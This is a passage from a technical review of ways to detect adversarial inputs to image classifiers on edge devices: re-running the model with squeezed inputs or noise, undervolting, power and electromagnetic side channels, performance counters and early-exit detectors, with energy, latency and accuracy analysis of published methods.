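The researchers also added the average of every channel in the three convolutional layers to the Mahalanobis detector's input, bringing its input to 232 numbers. By the formula above, its stored data grows from 144 to 56,144 numbers. Its detection rate for house numbers rose only from 4.9% to 5.4%. With the 128 averages from the last convolutional layer alone, its detection rate for heavy weight corruption fell from 66.4% to 1.3%.

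The eight numbers themselves are therefore the most likely reason TERMon misses attacks. It is less clear whether the channel averages would help, because the published results for the larger sets cover house numbers and corrupted weights but not FGSM or PGD. Lee and colleagues' high AUROC for FGSM suggests that channel averages can reveal attacks, at least in a deeper network and with a computationally demanding backward pass. Their detector also learned from attack examples, whereas the one in this test learned only from clean inputs.

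TERMon's comparison circuit fits easily on a small FPGA, but a faster chip or more precise arithmetic wouldn't help it catch FGSM attacks if its eight numbers are almost the same for attacked and harmless images. Sateesan and Dushku recommend testing candidate numbers against the intended threat, at the false-positive rate the device can accept, before building them into hardware. A developer can run this test on an ordinary computer.

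## Running the model again and comparing the answers

A detector can run the main model again with a small change to the input or the model and compare the two outputs, instead of reading the model's activations. If it changes only the input, it doesn't need access to the model's internal values.

### Why a second run can reveal an attack

An attacker who wants to keep a change small usually stops soon after the main model's answer flips. This leaves the adversarial input near a decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. Suppose a clean photograph scores 5 points higher for "cat" than for "dog", and an attack alters it until "dog" leads by half a point. Noise that shifts the gap between the two scores by up to one point can flip the answer for the attacked photograph but not for the clean one.

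The detector flags the input if

d(f(x), f′(x′)) > t

Here f(x) is the main model's output for the input x, f′(x′) is the output of the extra run, d is the distance between the two outputs and t is the threshold. The extra run can use an altered input x′, an altered model f′ or both.

If each extra run costs a fraction r of a normal one, k extra runs multiply the time or energy by

1 + k × r

When the device runs the same model on an altered copy of the image, r is close to 1. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports timings for a detector for CLIP-style models, which match images with text descriptions. On a data-centre GPU, the detector took 12.8 ms per image with only the original image, and 29.3 ms with three slightly altered copies as well. Each copy therefore added about 5.5 ms, close to the 5.9 ms for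 a simple confidence check that runs the model once.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compare the main model's output for an image with its outputs for simplified copies. They make the copies with filters called squeezers. One squeezer reduces the number of colour levels, for example from 256 to 32 per channel. Another replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 by 2 block. A third, non-local means, averages similar patches from a wider area. The score is

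score = max over squeezers s of ‖g(x) − g(xₛ)‖₁

where g(x) is the list of class probabilities, xₛ is the squeezed image and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The score ranges from 0 for identical outputs to 2 for complete disagreement. If the probabilities for three classes change from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.20, 0.75, 0.05), the score is 0.70 + 0.67 + 0.03 = 1.40. That is above 1.14, the threshold the researchers chose for CIFAR-10, so the detector would flag the image.

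| Images | Runs, including the first | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

Each of these averages covers about ten attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks but only 21% of the FGSM attacks, which make larger changes that squeezing may not remove. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.3%, the overall detection rate fell to 62%. He, Wei and colleagues found in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that attackers who know about the squeezers can get past them.

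Adversarial patches may be harder to catch this way. Thys and colleagues designed theirs to keep working under noise and changes in brightness, so a slightly altered copy of the frame may well produce the same wrong answer.

Ordinary image compression can cause false alarms. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that alters each image and records how the outputs of several deepfake classifiers shift. Harmless images re-saved as JPEGs at quality 50 to 80 produced almost the same pattern of shifts as attacks, with a cosine similarity above 0.92 (1 means identical). A developer therefore needs to set the detector's threshold using images compressed the way the device's camera compresses them.

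### Noise inside the model

Attackers can also push an input further past the boundary. In the earlier example, "dog" could lead by 5 points instead of half a point, often without a change that a person would notice. A little noise would then not flip the answer. More noise might, but it would also flip the answers for many clean images.

The detector in *HASI* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) runs the main model normally, then runs it again with noise added by ignoring some of its weights. It adjusts the noise to each input, ignoring more weights when the first answer is more confident. It then compares the two lists of probabilities using the same distance measure as feature squeezing.

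HASI caught an average of 87% of attacks on two image classifiers (86% on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet50), with a false-positive rate of 6%. Feature squeezing caught 55% of the same attacks on VGG16 and 79% on ResNet50, with false-positive rates of 6% and 3%. In one test with high-confidence attacks on VGG16, HASI caught 93% and feature squeezing caught 4%.

The noisy run can be faster than the first because the hardware skips the dropped weights. On an FPGA with circuits designed for this, HASI took 1.58 to 2 times as long as the main model alone. The software version took 14 to 20 times as long on a GPU according to the paper's abstract, or 6 to 20 times according to its results section.

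Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) developed the method further in *DNNShield*. They found that dropping weights completely at random raised the false-positive rate above 90%, because it sometimes removed large, important weights. DNNShield therefore drops a random number of weights from each filter, starting with the smallest.

DNNShield also adapts the number of runs to the input:

1. It runs the main model normally and uses the confidence of the answer to set the noise level.
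2. It makes a noisy run and measures the distance between the two outputs. A very small distance means the input is clean, and a very large one means it is an attack.
3. If the distance is in between, it makes another noisy run and averages the distances so far. It then applies less strict thresholds, which leave fewer inputs undecided.
4. It stops after four or eight noisy runs, depending on the setting, and treats an input that is still undecided as harmless.

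One noisy run is enough for over 80% of harmless inputs, and fewer than 10% need more than two. On the FPGA, the average time was 1.53 times the main model's for ResNet50 and 2 times for VGG16. The added circuits raised the chip's power draw by about 4%, so the energy per input was roughly 1.6 to 2.1 times the main model's.

However, a blocking check has to allow for the slowest inputs. An input can take five runs in total with a limit of four noisy runs, or nine with a limit of eight. At 30 frames a second, up to three harmless frames every second could need more than two noisy runs.

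Without these circuits, DNNShield running in software on a desktop GPU took 15 to 25 times as long as the main model, mostly because of a slow random-number function. Better code might remove much of that delay, but Samavatian and colleagues didn't test this.

### Lowering the voltage

A chip can also produce noise without special circuits or random-number software if its supply voltage is lowered. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, and if a signal arrives after the clock tick, the chip may store a wrong bit. Lowering the voltage also saves energy.

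Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021), in *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, use both effects. The device runs the main model at normal voltage and again at reduced voltage, then flags the input if the predicted class changes. They measured power and running time on a ZCU104 FPGA board running VGG16. At 0.660 volts, the two runs together used 1.72 times the energy of one normal run, and at 0.652 volts they used 1.67 times. The extra run used about 70% as much energy as a normal one, but the latency doubled.

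The saving may matter little on a device that spends most of its energy on something else. On the battery-powered doorway camera described earlier, a second run that used 30% less energy would save about 0.13 mJ per picture, or 1% of the camera's total energy use.

The detection results are less certain than the energy measurements because they come from a software simulation. The voltage range that produced errors without stopping the accelerator was only about 12 millivolts wide, and the software on the board's processor, which shared the accelerator's power supply, often crashed within it. Majumdar and colleagues therefore added artificial errors to the accelerator's arithmetic and evaluated detection in simulation. The method caught an average of 90% of attacks on VGG16 and 77% on DenseNet, a classifier for CIFAR-10. In a comparison where it wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless images,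 it caught 85% on VGG16 and 81% on DenseNet.

Manufacturing differences mean that every chip has its own usable voltage range, so the manufacturer would have to calibrate each device. This takes some precision, because the probability of an error rises exponentially as the voltage approaches the chip's minimum:

P(error) ≈ e^(−β(V − V_min))

V is the supply voltage, V_min is the lowest stable voltage and β is a constant for the chip. Heat and ageing change how fast transistors switch, so a setting that works in a cool, new device may cause crashes later. Letting software lower the voltage also creates a security risk, since attackers have used this control to break into protected areas of Intel processors.

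The errors also have to be large enough to change an answer. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) lowered the voltage of a desktop RTX 3090 GPU to its lowest stable level. Almost all the errors affected the last digits of 32-bit floating-point numbers, and a trained model was nearly as accurate as at normal voltage. An undervolted second run on that GPU would probably catch few attacks. The FPGA simulation assumed much larger errors, which flipped half the bits in each affected 8-bit value.

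Omidi and colleagues instead undervolt the GPU during training, when small errors can add up over millions of steps. Power use fell by 34–39%, and the trained models resisted PGD attacks better, although the gain was smaller for MobileNetV3 than for simpler networks. The finished model runs at normal voltage, so the edge device avoids both the crashes and the second run.

### Fewer or cheaper runs

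Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) show in *Beyond False Stability* that one extra run can be enough to detect an attack if the noise is strong. They add noise to an image and measure how far CLIP's internal description of it moves. With weak noise, the descriptions of attacked images moved slightly less than those of clean images, the opposite of what the decision-boundary explanation predicts. With stronger noise, they moved much more than those of clean images. Their explanation is that the attack places an image in a small pocket of similar wrong answers, and only strong noise can push it out.

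The detector adds noise six times as strong as the attack's largest change to a pixel. It runs the model one extra time and starts a computationally heavier defence only if the model's description of the image changes enough. It did not trigger that defence on 90.3% of clean images, which implies a false-positive rate of just under 10%. When it replaced the weak-noise trigger of an earlier defence, accuracy on clean images rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on attacked images stayed at about 70%.

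However, the difference between clean and attacked images largely disappeared in adversarially trained models, so a designer can't expect this detector to add much protection to them. The main tests also used attackers who didn't know about the detector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, using four views of each CIFAR-10 image, caught 92.9% of PGD attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Without the extra runs and the features that compare the views, it caught 86.6%, but throughput rose from 34 to 78 images a second. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that also avoids extra runs. It looks for inconsistencies between the layers of a single run, which requires access to the model's activations.

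Another option is to use a second model that needs less energy. *EMPIR* (2020) combines full-precision and low-precision copies of a network, because low-precision copies are often harder to fool. A detector could instead compare the copies' answers. Under the energy figures Moitra and colleagues assume, an 8-bit copy of a 16-bit model needs a quarter of the energy for arithmetic, so running both would take 1.25 times the arithmetic energy of the 16-bit model alone. If the main model already uses 8-bit numbers, as on many edge devices, the second copy would need fewer than 8 bits to save energy.

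Disagreement between such copies is an unreliable sign of a strong attack. When Samavatian and colleagues compared a full model with versions that used fewer bits or approximate arithmetic, the detection rate fell below 50% for high-confidence attacks.

### How many runs fit in one frame

The number of runs that fit on a Jetson Orin Nano can be estimated from the times Martín and colleagues' networks needed on the whole GPU. If T is the time per frame, o is the time for everything else and t is the time per run, the number of runs is

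n = (T − o) / t, rounded down

The table assumes that preparing the images and comparing the outputs takes 5 ms, which leaves 28.3 ms per frame at 30 frames a second and 61.7 ms at 15. The counts include the main model's normal run.

| Main model | Time per run | Runs at 30 frames a second | Runs at 15 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 7.5 ms | 3 | 8 |
| ResNet18 | 7.9 ms | 3 | 7 |
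| ConvNeXt Base | 17.2 ms | 1 | 3 |
| ViT-L/32 | 23.8 ms | 1 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 30.3 ms | 0 | 2 |

At 30 frames a second, only the two small networks leave time for a second run. Feature squeezing with three squeezers needs four runs. With MobileNetV2, these take 35 ms, which is 1.7 ms too long.

Dropping two of the three squeezers would solve this and reduce detection only slightly. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the 2 by 2 median filter alone caught 83.6% of attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.5% for all three squeezers together. On ImageNet, it caught 81.6% instead of 85.9%. Using only this filter requires two runs of the model, which take 20 ms with MobileNetV2, including the 5 ms for other work.

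Batching can also help, because all the copies come from the same frame and can run together without waiting for the next frame. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, batches of 16 cut YOLOv8n's time per image by about a third. A similar saving would cut the time for four runs of MobileNetV2 from 30 to about 20 ms, although a batch of four may save less. HASI can't put its normal and noisy runs in the same batch, because it needs the normal run's answer to set the noise level.

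A detector that keeps up with the camera can still miss a deadline. In the earlier car example, the main model takes 40 ms and the detector has 20 ms, so running the full model again afterwards would take twice the available time. With a second processor of the same speed, the car could run the model on a squeezed copy of the input in parallel and add only the 5 ms transfer time. HASI's noisy run would have to wait for the main model to finish, so a second processor wouldn't help it meet the deadline.

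## Reading power draw and other physical traces

Each run of the main model affects the chip's power draw and the electromagnetic field around it. A detector can measure these effects without running the model a second time, which would take extra time and energy. It needs the model's answer but not its weights, activations or even the input, so it suits a licensed black-box model.

### Why power draw depends on the data

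Each wire on a digital chip acts as a tiny capacitor, and charging it takes energy. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly

P = α × C × V² × f

Here C is the total capacitance, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency and α is the share of the capacitance that switches in each clock cycle. The first three usually stay steady during a run, but α depends on the numbers the chip handles. For example, a register holding 00001111 switches one bit when it changes to 00001110 and all eight when it changes to 11110000.

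An attack changes the main model's activations and therefore these bits. A detector can compare an image's trace with the traces of clean inputs in the predicted class and flag the image if its trace doesn't match, as TERMon does with activations.

Attackers can use the same signal. Researchers have long recovered secret encryption keys from power and electromagnetic traces. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes training models to extract sensitive words from 120,750 traces of a language model on an edge device, covering 50 words such as "cancer" and "HIV". A trace can therefore be as private as the input, and a detector that sends traces to another chip has to protect them.

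### Electromagnetic traces

In *EMShepherd*, Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2023) used electromagnetic traces to detect adversarial inputs. They placed a probe at an FPGA board with a neural-network accelerator and recorded each run with an oscilloscope.

EMShepherd splits the trace into segments, one for each burst of activity, and computes the strength of each frequency over time. It keeps only 15 of 256 frequency bands, those around the accelerator's 150 MHz clock. A separate neural network for each segment then predicts the class of the image from the trace alone. With ten classes of clothing, most of these networks were right 23% to 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

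EMShepherd collects the networks' scores for all segments into a list. For each class, it trains an autoencoder, which compresses its input and reconstructs it, on the lists from clean images. It flags a new input if the autoencoder for the predicted class reconstructs that input's list badly. EMShepherd caught over 90% of attacks of five kinds, with a false-positive rate below 10%.

This result shows that the trace contains a useful signal, but EMShepherd is far too large for a small device. It reads the segments with VGG-11 networks, each much larger than the five-layer LeNet-5 they protect. Paul and Zuzak list its latency as 169 ms. Ding and colleagues count privacy among its advantages because the detector never receives the image, but that claim is weaker because a network can often identify the type of clothing from the trace.

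### Currents in analog arrays

Current that depends on the data is much easier to measure in analog arrays. These arrays store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell and apply the inputs as voltages. Each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up to a weighted sum of the inputs.

In *DetectX*, Moitra and Panda (2021) added up the sizes of all the column currents in the main model's first layer. The total was slightly higher for attacked images, but the totals for clean and attacked images overlapped too much for reliable detection. So they retrained the main model to push the totals apart, aiming for 0.1 on clean images and 0.6 on attacked ones. They then froze the first layer and trained the other layers to resist weak attacks.

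In simulation, one check takes about 2.7 nanojoules, less than a hundred-thousandth of what the doorway camera's main model uses per run. The retraining is a bigger drawback, because it lowered the share of clean images that the system both accepted and classified correctly from 87% to 80.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.5% to 42.2% on TinyImageNet. The detector's AUROC was at least 0.895 for every attack on CIFAR-10 but only 0.65 for the weakest PGD attack on TinyImageNet, where 59.4% of attacks got past the detector and fooled the main model.

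These detection results assume perfect memory cells. In a separate test, Moitra and Panda found that variation between cells lowers the AUROC. They call DetectX immune to adaptive attacks because it contains no neural network, but they tested only attacks that targeted the main model's error. The total current is a simple function of the input, so an attacker could try to keep the current low while fooling the model. DetectX also needs full access to the main model for retraining, so it doesn't suit a licensed model.

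### How AdvScan works

AdvScan detects attacks on microcontrollers from the chip's power draw, without a neural network in the detector or any change to the main model. Paul and Zuzak put a 10-ohm resistor, called a shunt, in series with the power supply. The voltage across the shunt is ten times the current in amps, and an analog-to-digital converter samples that voltage 5,000 times while the chip computes the main model's last layer. If the chip draws 20 milliamps, the shunt lowers its supply by 0.2 volts and wastes 4 milliwatts.

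A single raw trace is too noisy to reveal an attack. In the frequency spectra of 150 traces, the researchers found a consistent peak at 26.25 MHz, which they attribute to the chip's activity. AdvScan therefore uses a band-pass filter to remove everything more than 10 kHz above or below that frequency.

Before deployment, the developer records about 100 harmless inputs for each class and picks one filtered trace at random as the template. The developer then calculates the Pearson correlation between the template and each of the other traces:

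r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the samples of the two traces, and ā and b̄ are their averages. The result is 1 if the traces have the same shape and about 0 if they are unrelated. These correlations show how much harmless traces normally vary.

On the device, AdvScan filters the new trace and correlates it with the template for the predicted class. Suppose harmless traces for "dog" have an average correlation of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A new trace with a correlation of 0.88 is two standard deviations below average, which is fairly normal, but one with a correlation of 0.84 is six below. A t-test turns this distance into a p-value, the probability that a harmless trace would be at least that far from the average. AdvScan flags the input if the p-value is below 0.00001.

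Paul and Zuzak chose the last layer because it gave the lowest p-values for attacks in both models they examined. But the best layer may depend on the hardware. On Ding and colleagues' FPGA, the convolutional layers were the most informative, and the last layers ran too fast to give much signal.

### Detection results and speed

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers and three small models, using FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks.

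| Main model and data | Inputs per chip | Missed, STM32F303RC | Missed, STM32L562RE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 46,000 | 4 | 2 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 46,000 | 7 | 3 |
| DS-CNN, spoken words | 67,200 | 15 | 9 |

AdvScan missed 40 attacks among 318,400 inputs and raised no false alarms. TERMon, by contrast, missed most attacks on CIFAR-10. Paul and Zuzak don't say how many of the inputs were attacks, so AdvScan's exact detection rate is unknown. They report that it detected 99.984% of attacks, but that figure matches the share of all inputs, including harmless ones, that it classified correctly on the STM32F303RC.

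The absence of false alarms is also surprising because image classifiers make mistakes even without an attacker. Ding and colleagues' larger classifier got 9.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images wrong. When a model mistakes an ordinary cat for a dog, its activations may differ from those for a typical dog, yet AdvScan flagged no such image. It would help to know how many of the harmless test images the main model misclassified.

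The time until AdvScan reaches a decision is

total time = max(inference, capture) + transfer + processing

Inference takes 0.96 ms and processing takes 1.65 ms. Capturing 5,000 samples takes about 1 ms with the microcontroller's own converter and 0.05 ms with a faster external one. Each trace is 10,000 bytes, so sending it to a second chip over a slow link causes a long delay.

| Where the check runs | Total time |
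|---|---|
| On the same microcontroller | about 2.6 ms |
| Second chip, SPI link at 8 Mbit/s | 12.6 ms |
| Second chip, I²C link at 400 kbit/s | 228 ms |
| Second chip, UART link at 115.2 kbit/s | 871 ms |

Paul and Zuzak measured the times for inference, capture and processing but calculated the transfer times from the speed of each link. If AdvScan ran as a blocking check on the same chip, it would add about 1.64 ms to each inference. Memory may be a tighter limit, since ten class templates, each with 5,000 16-bit samples, take up 100 KB.

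### Which model takes 0.96 ms?

Paul and Zuzak give one inference time, 0.9631 ms, but don't name the model. That time is too short for a complete run of a standard ResNet-20, which needs about 41 million multiply-and-add operations for a CIFAR-10 image. At its top speed of 72 MHz, the STM32F303RC runs about 69,000 clock cycles in 0.9631 ms. At two operations per cycle, ResNet-20 would take at least 280 ms.

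The figure may describe the smallest model or only the last layer. This uncertainty matters less for AdvScan's added delay, which depends mainly on the length of the trace. For a model that takes 280 ms, 1.65 ms of processing would add less than 1%. But the total of 2.6 ms doesn't apply to all three models.

### The sampling problem

A converter normally has to take more than two samples per cycle to record a signal. A signal at 26.25 MHz therefore needs over 52.5 million samples a second. The external converter takes 105 million, but those on the microcontrollers take only 5.14 and 5.33 million.

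A converter that samples too slowly records a fast signal as a slower one, an effect called aliasing. At 5.14 million samples a second, a 26.25 MHz signal would appear at about 0.55 MHz. AdvScan could filter around that frequency instead if the converter's input circuit lets the fast signal through, but noise from many other frequencies would appear there too. Paul and Zuzak describe only the 26.25 MHz filter, and they don't say which converter produced their detection results. If it was the external converter, the low miss count and the 2.6 ms may come from different setups.

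The peak also needs another check, because 26.25 MHz is exactly a quarter of the external converter's sampling rate. The researchers may have synchronized the two clocks, which is common in power analysis, or the converter itself may have produced the peak. Repeating the measurement at a different sampling rate would help settle this.

The filter is also very narrow for such a short trace. A filter with a 20 kHz band takes roughly 50 microseconds to respond, but the external converter's trace lasts only 48 microseconds. The filtered trace is therefore close to a single steady wave, and its correlation with the template depends mostly on how precisely the two line up in time. An error of one sample shifts a 26.25 MHz wave by a quarter of a cycle, which alone could reduce the correlation between two identical waves from 1 to about 0.

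In the experiments, trigger signals marked the start and end of the last layer. An owner who can't modify a licensed program would have to find the layer by its pattern in a longer trace. Paul and Zuzak suggest this method but don't report how accurate it is with AdvScan.

### A mismatch in the statistics

The t-test formula in the paper is

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n)

This formula tests whether the average of n measurements, x̄, differs from an expected value μ₀, where s is the standard deviation. But AdvScan has to test one new measurement. With 100 harmless traces, dividing s by √n makes the allowed range ten times too narrow. A harmless trace half a standard deviation from the average would trigger an alarm, and AdvScan would flag nearly two thirds of harmless inputs.

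A suitable test for a single new correlation r is

t = (r − r̄) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

where r̄ is the average for the harmless traces. With this version, a trace has to lie about 4.7 standard deviations from the average before AdvScan flags it, so zero false alarms would be plausible. The researchers' software may well use something similar, but a developer who followed the printed formula would get a useless detector.

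### Temperature, ageing and other copies of the device

A chip's power draw changes with temperature and as the chip ages, and a battery's voltage falls as it empties. Any of these can make harmless traces less similar to the template. If all correlations fell by two standard deviations, about 1 in 270 harmless inputs would trigger an alarm, or about one every four and a half minutes for a camera that takes one picture a second. If they fell by three standard deviations, about 1 in 22 harmless inputs would trigger an alarm.

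Paul and Zuzak acknowledge this problem and suggest repeating the setup from time to time. For a ten-class model, that means running about 1,000 inputs known to be harmless. A factory sensor could store these inputs and run them at night, but a template recorded on a cold night may not suit a hot afternoon. Separate templates for several temperatures would take up more memory.

Templates may not carry over from one device to another either. In *EM-X-DL*, Danial, Das and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to recover encryption keys from the electromagnetic traces of a simple 8-bit microcontroller. They used traces from several carefully chosen devices so that the network would work on other copies of the chip. Paul and Zuzak built new templates for each of the two types of microcontroller they tested. A manufacturer might therefore have to record templates for every camera it sells,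 which would take time on the production line.

### Weakening the attack is a limited test

Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knows AdvScan's method and threshold. The attacker starts with a strong perturbation and weakens it step by step until AdvScan stops flagging the image, then checks whether the main model still gives a wrong answer. In 500 trials for each attack, the main model never did.

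So weakening these attacks isn't enough to get past AdvScan, at least for the one handwritten digit and one CIFAR-10 image the researchers used. But the attacker never searched for a perturbation that makes the power trace look normal. AdvScan reads only the last layer, so someone with access to the model could try to make the values entering that layer match those of a real image from the target class. If they matched closely, the chip would do nearly the same calculations and draw nearly the same power. Ding and colleagues call such attacks on EMShepherd "extremely hard" because the electromagnetic signal is so complex, but they don't test one. An attacker may not need to model the signal if matching the activations is enough.

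### No signal in a Jetson's telemetry

Bouhlal and Brust, at the German Aerospace Center, looked for signs of attack in a much larger computer's own power readings and found none. Their Jetson AGX Orin ran a model that outlines ships in satellite images. They recorded three groups of features for each image:

- image features, such as texture, brightness and the strength of different frequencies
- model features, including running times and statistics of the output
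- board telemetry, including power draw, temperature, memory use and processor load.

They trained a separate classifier for each group and each type of altered image, using 14,000 images for training and 6,000 for testing. Half of the images were clean. The table gives the AUROC for some of the ten alterations.

| Alteration | Image features | Model features | Board telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
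| FGSM | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.493 |
| PGD | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.489 |
| Strong random noise | 1.000 | 0.654 | 0.492 |
| Strong blur | 1.000 | 0.568 | 0.484 |
| Heavy salt-and-pepper noise | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.501 |

Telemetry was no better than guessing at detecting any of the ten attacks, with an AUROC between 0.484 and 0.507. For FGSM, the telemetry classifier flagged 47.7% of attacked images and 48.6% of clean ones. Among the model features, the most useful came from the output, while running times were of little use.

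Each classifier was tested on the same alteration, at the same strength, that it had trained on, so the seemingly perfect scores from image features don't show how well a classifier would catch an unfamiliar attack. This setup makes the telemetry's failure more convincing, because even a classifier trained on thousands of examples of the attack couldn't detect it from telemetry.

### Why the two results differ

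The sampling rate is probably the most important difference. NVIDIA's monitoring tool, Tegrastats, took a reading every 10 ms, while AdvScan's external converter samples about a million times as often. Power differences that last a few clock cycles don't show up in the Jetson's readings.

The Jetson's chip also does many more calculations at once. A small microcontroller does only a few, so each power sample reflects a few numbers, whereas the AGX Orin's GPU has 2,048 cores. If each core's power varied independently with its data, the variation relative to total power would be about 45 times smaller than for a single core, because relative variation shrinks with the square root of the number of cores.

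Tegrastats measures the whole board, so the many other processes on the Jetson's full Linux system add noise. Bouhlal and Brust give this as one likely reason for their result. The other is that small perturbations barely change the hardware's activity.

EMShepherd suggests that complexity and background load don't completely hide the signal. The accelerator used in the paper can do 1,600 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, and the board also ran Linux. But Ding and colleagues used an oscilloscope and filtered the signal around the accelerator's clock frequency. A similar probe might also find a signal on a Jetson, though nobody has shown this for adversarial inputs.

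AdvScan's 10-ohm shunt resistor wouldn't work on a Jetson drawing 30 watts from a 12-volt supply. The board would draw 2.5 amps, and passing that current through the resistor would take 25 volts, more than the supply provides. A much smaller resistor would avoid this problem but produce a smaller voltage to measure, and the board's regulators and capacitors would smooth out much of the fast variation.

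AdvScan and EMShepherd also rely on the model predicting a single class, because they compare each trace with normal traces for that class. A model that outlines ships outputs a map of the whole image, so it is not obvious which normal traces to use.

### Hardware performance counters

Many processors also have hardware performance counters, which count events such as cache misses, where the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. Software can read these counters quickly and without an added sensor. On most Linux systems, the standard tool can track only six to eight types of event at once, according to *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?* (2018).

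*AdvHunter* (2024) describes a detector that uses these counters and needs only the main model's predicted label. Bouhlal and Brust report that its accuracy reached up to 99.25% when it used cache misses. They also review two studies with weaker results. Derasari, Koppineedi and Venkataramani (2020) found that FGSM changed some counters by about 1%, but not consistently enough to detect attacks. Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021) monitored GPUs and reached 80% to 90% accuracy for some attacks on a simple dataset, but only 65% to 70% on harder datasets.

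Differences in software may explain part of these mixed results. If a program skips multiplications by zero, an attack that changes which activations are zero also changes the number of operations and memory reads. These counts should hardly change if the program runs the same instructions for every input.

*A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (2023), which examines counters as a defence against attacks on a processor's cache, describes two further problems that affect any security use. Counts can vary between runs of the same program, and they can include events from other programs because the hardware doesn't separate one application from another. A phone or car computer runs many programs at once, so a detector tested on an otherwise idle processor may do much worse there. If the main model runs on a GPU or neural accelerator, the CPU's counters also miss most of its calculations and mainly record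 the work of preparing data and starting each operation.

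## Checking early, checking less often, or checking elsewhere

A device can reduce the average resources it uses for attack detection without switching to a less demanding detector. It can stop as soon as the result is clear, run a computationally intensive check on only some inputs, or send inputs to a more powerful computer.

### Stopping the main model early

A detector that reads activations from an early layer can stop the main model before the remaining layers run. Let h be the cost of the layers up to that point, d the cost of the detector, r the cost of the remaining layers and q the share of inputs the detector flags. The expected cost per input is

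h + d + (1 − q) × r

Without a detector, each input costs h + r. The detector therefore saves energy only if q is greater than d/r.

Sterneck and colleagues placed their detector by measuring how strongly an attack disturbs each layer. They ran a clean image and its attacked version through the main model and calculated

sensitivity = √((a_adv − a)²)

where a and a_adv are a layer's activations for the two images. In VGG19, the sensitivity peaked at layers 4 and 7, and they put the detector, a small two-layer classifier, after layer 7. It caught attacks more reliably there than after layer 15. The last few layers were also sensitive, but a detector that far back would save almost nothing.

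The researchers estimated energy use for a ResNet18 with the detector after its fifth layer. The figures appear to cover 10,000 images, and the totals are calculated from the published values.

| Share of attacks | Arithmetic | Memory access | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 6.93 J | 3.43 J | 10.36 J | |
| 0% | 6.97 J | 3.93 J | 10.90 J | +5% |
| 1% | 6.92 J | 3.90 J | 10.82 J | +4% |
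| 99% | 2.25 J | 0.65 J | 2.90 J | −72% |

The detector saves more energy as the share of attacks grows, and it saves as much as it uses when about 7% of inputs are attacks. Few cameras are likely to see that many. When almost all inputs are clean, adding the detector increases energy use by about 5% over running the main model alone, though the protection may justify this.

These estimates assume that the detector catches every attack and never stops a clean image. That was close to true for the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, where the detector reached an AUROC of 1.0 after training on a weak version of the attack. But on CIFAR-100, with attacks made using a different model, the detector flagged nearly every clean image. A detector that fails this way would appear to save a lot of energy, because the main model would rarely run to completion.

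### Stopping the detector early

The RobustEdge detector from Moitra and colleagues is separate from the main model and can stop after any of its own three layers. After each layer, it compares its score, the average size of that layer's outputs, with limits taken from 1,000 clean images:

- If the score is below the 62nd percentile, the detector accepts the image and stops.
- If the score is above the 97th percentile, it flags the image and stops.
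- If the score is in between, it runs the next layer. The last layer has a single threshold, at the 92nd percentile.

On a Raspberry Pi 4, the detector took 0.3 ms if it stopped after the first layer, 0.6 ms after the second and 1.3 ms after the third. If p₂ and p₃ are the shares of images that reach the second and third layers, the expected time is

0.3 + 0.3 × p₂ + 0.7 × p₃ ms

The current rose by the same amount in each case, so energy use was proportional to time. In a test with 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images, early exit cut the detector's energy use by 66%, which implies an average of 0.44 ms per image.

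Real traffic contains far fewer attacks, so the clean images matter most. With these limits, 65% of them (62% + 3%) leave after the first layer, so p₂ is 0.35. If the scores at different layers are unrelated, 65% of the rest leave after the second layer and p₃ is about 0.12. The average check then takes 0.49 ms, 62% less than a full run, and uses 0.29 mJ, compared with the 0.78 mJ calculated earlier.

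The scores are probably related, so more clean images may reach the last layer, but the 66% result limits how many. Every attacked image takes at least 0.3 ms, so the clean images in that test can't have averaged more than 0.58 ms. Early exit therefore saves at least 55% on clean traffic. RobustEdge, unlike Sterneck and colleagues' design, can also stop early for clean images, so its saving depends much less on the share of attacks.

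If the scores were unrelated, the detector would flag about 5% of clean images with these limits. That fits the published results for CIFAR-100, where the share of clean images that the system both accepted and classified correctly fell from 62% to 59%. Moving the lower limit closer to the final threshold lets more images leave early, but the researchers found that it also made the detector worse at telling attacks from clean images.

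As a blocking check, RobustEdge would still need a latency budget of 1.3 ms.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

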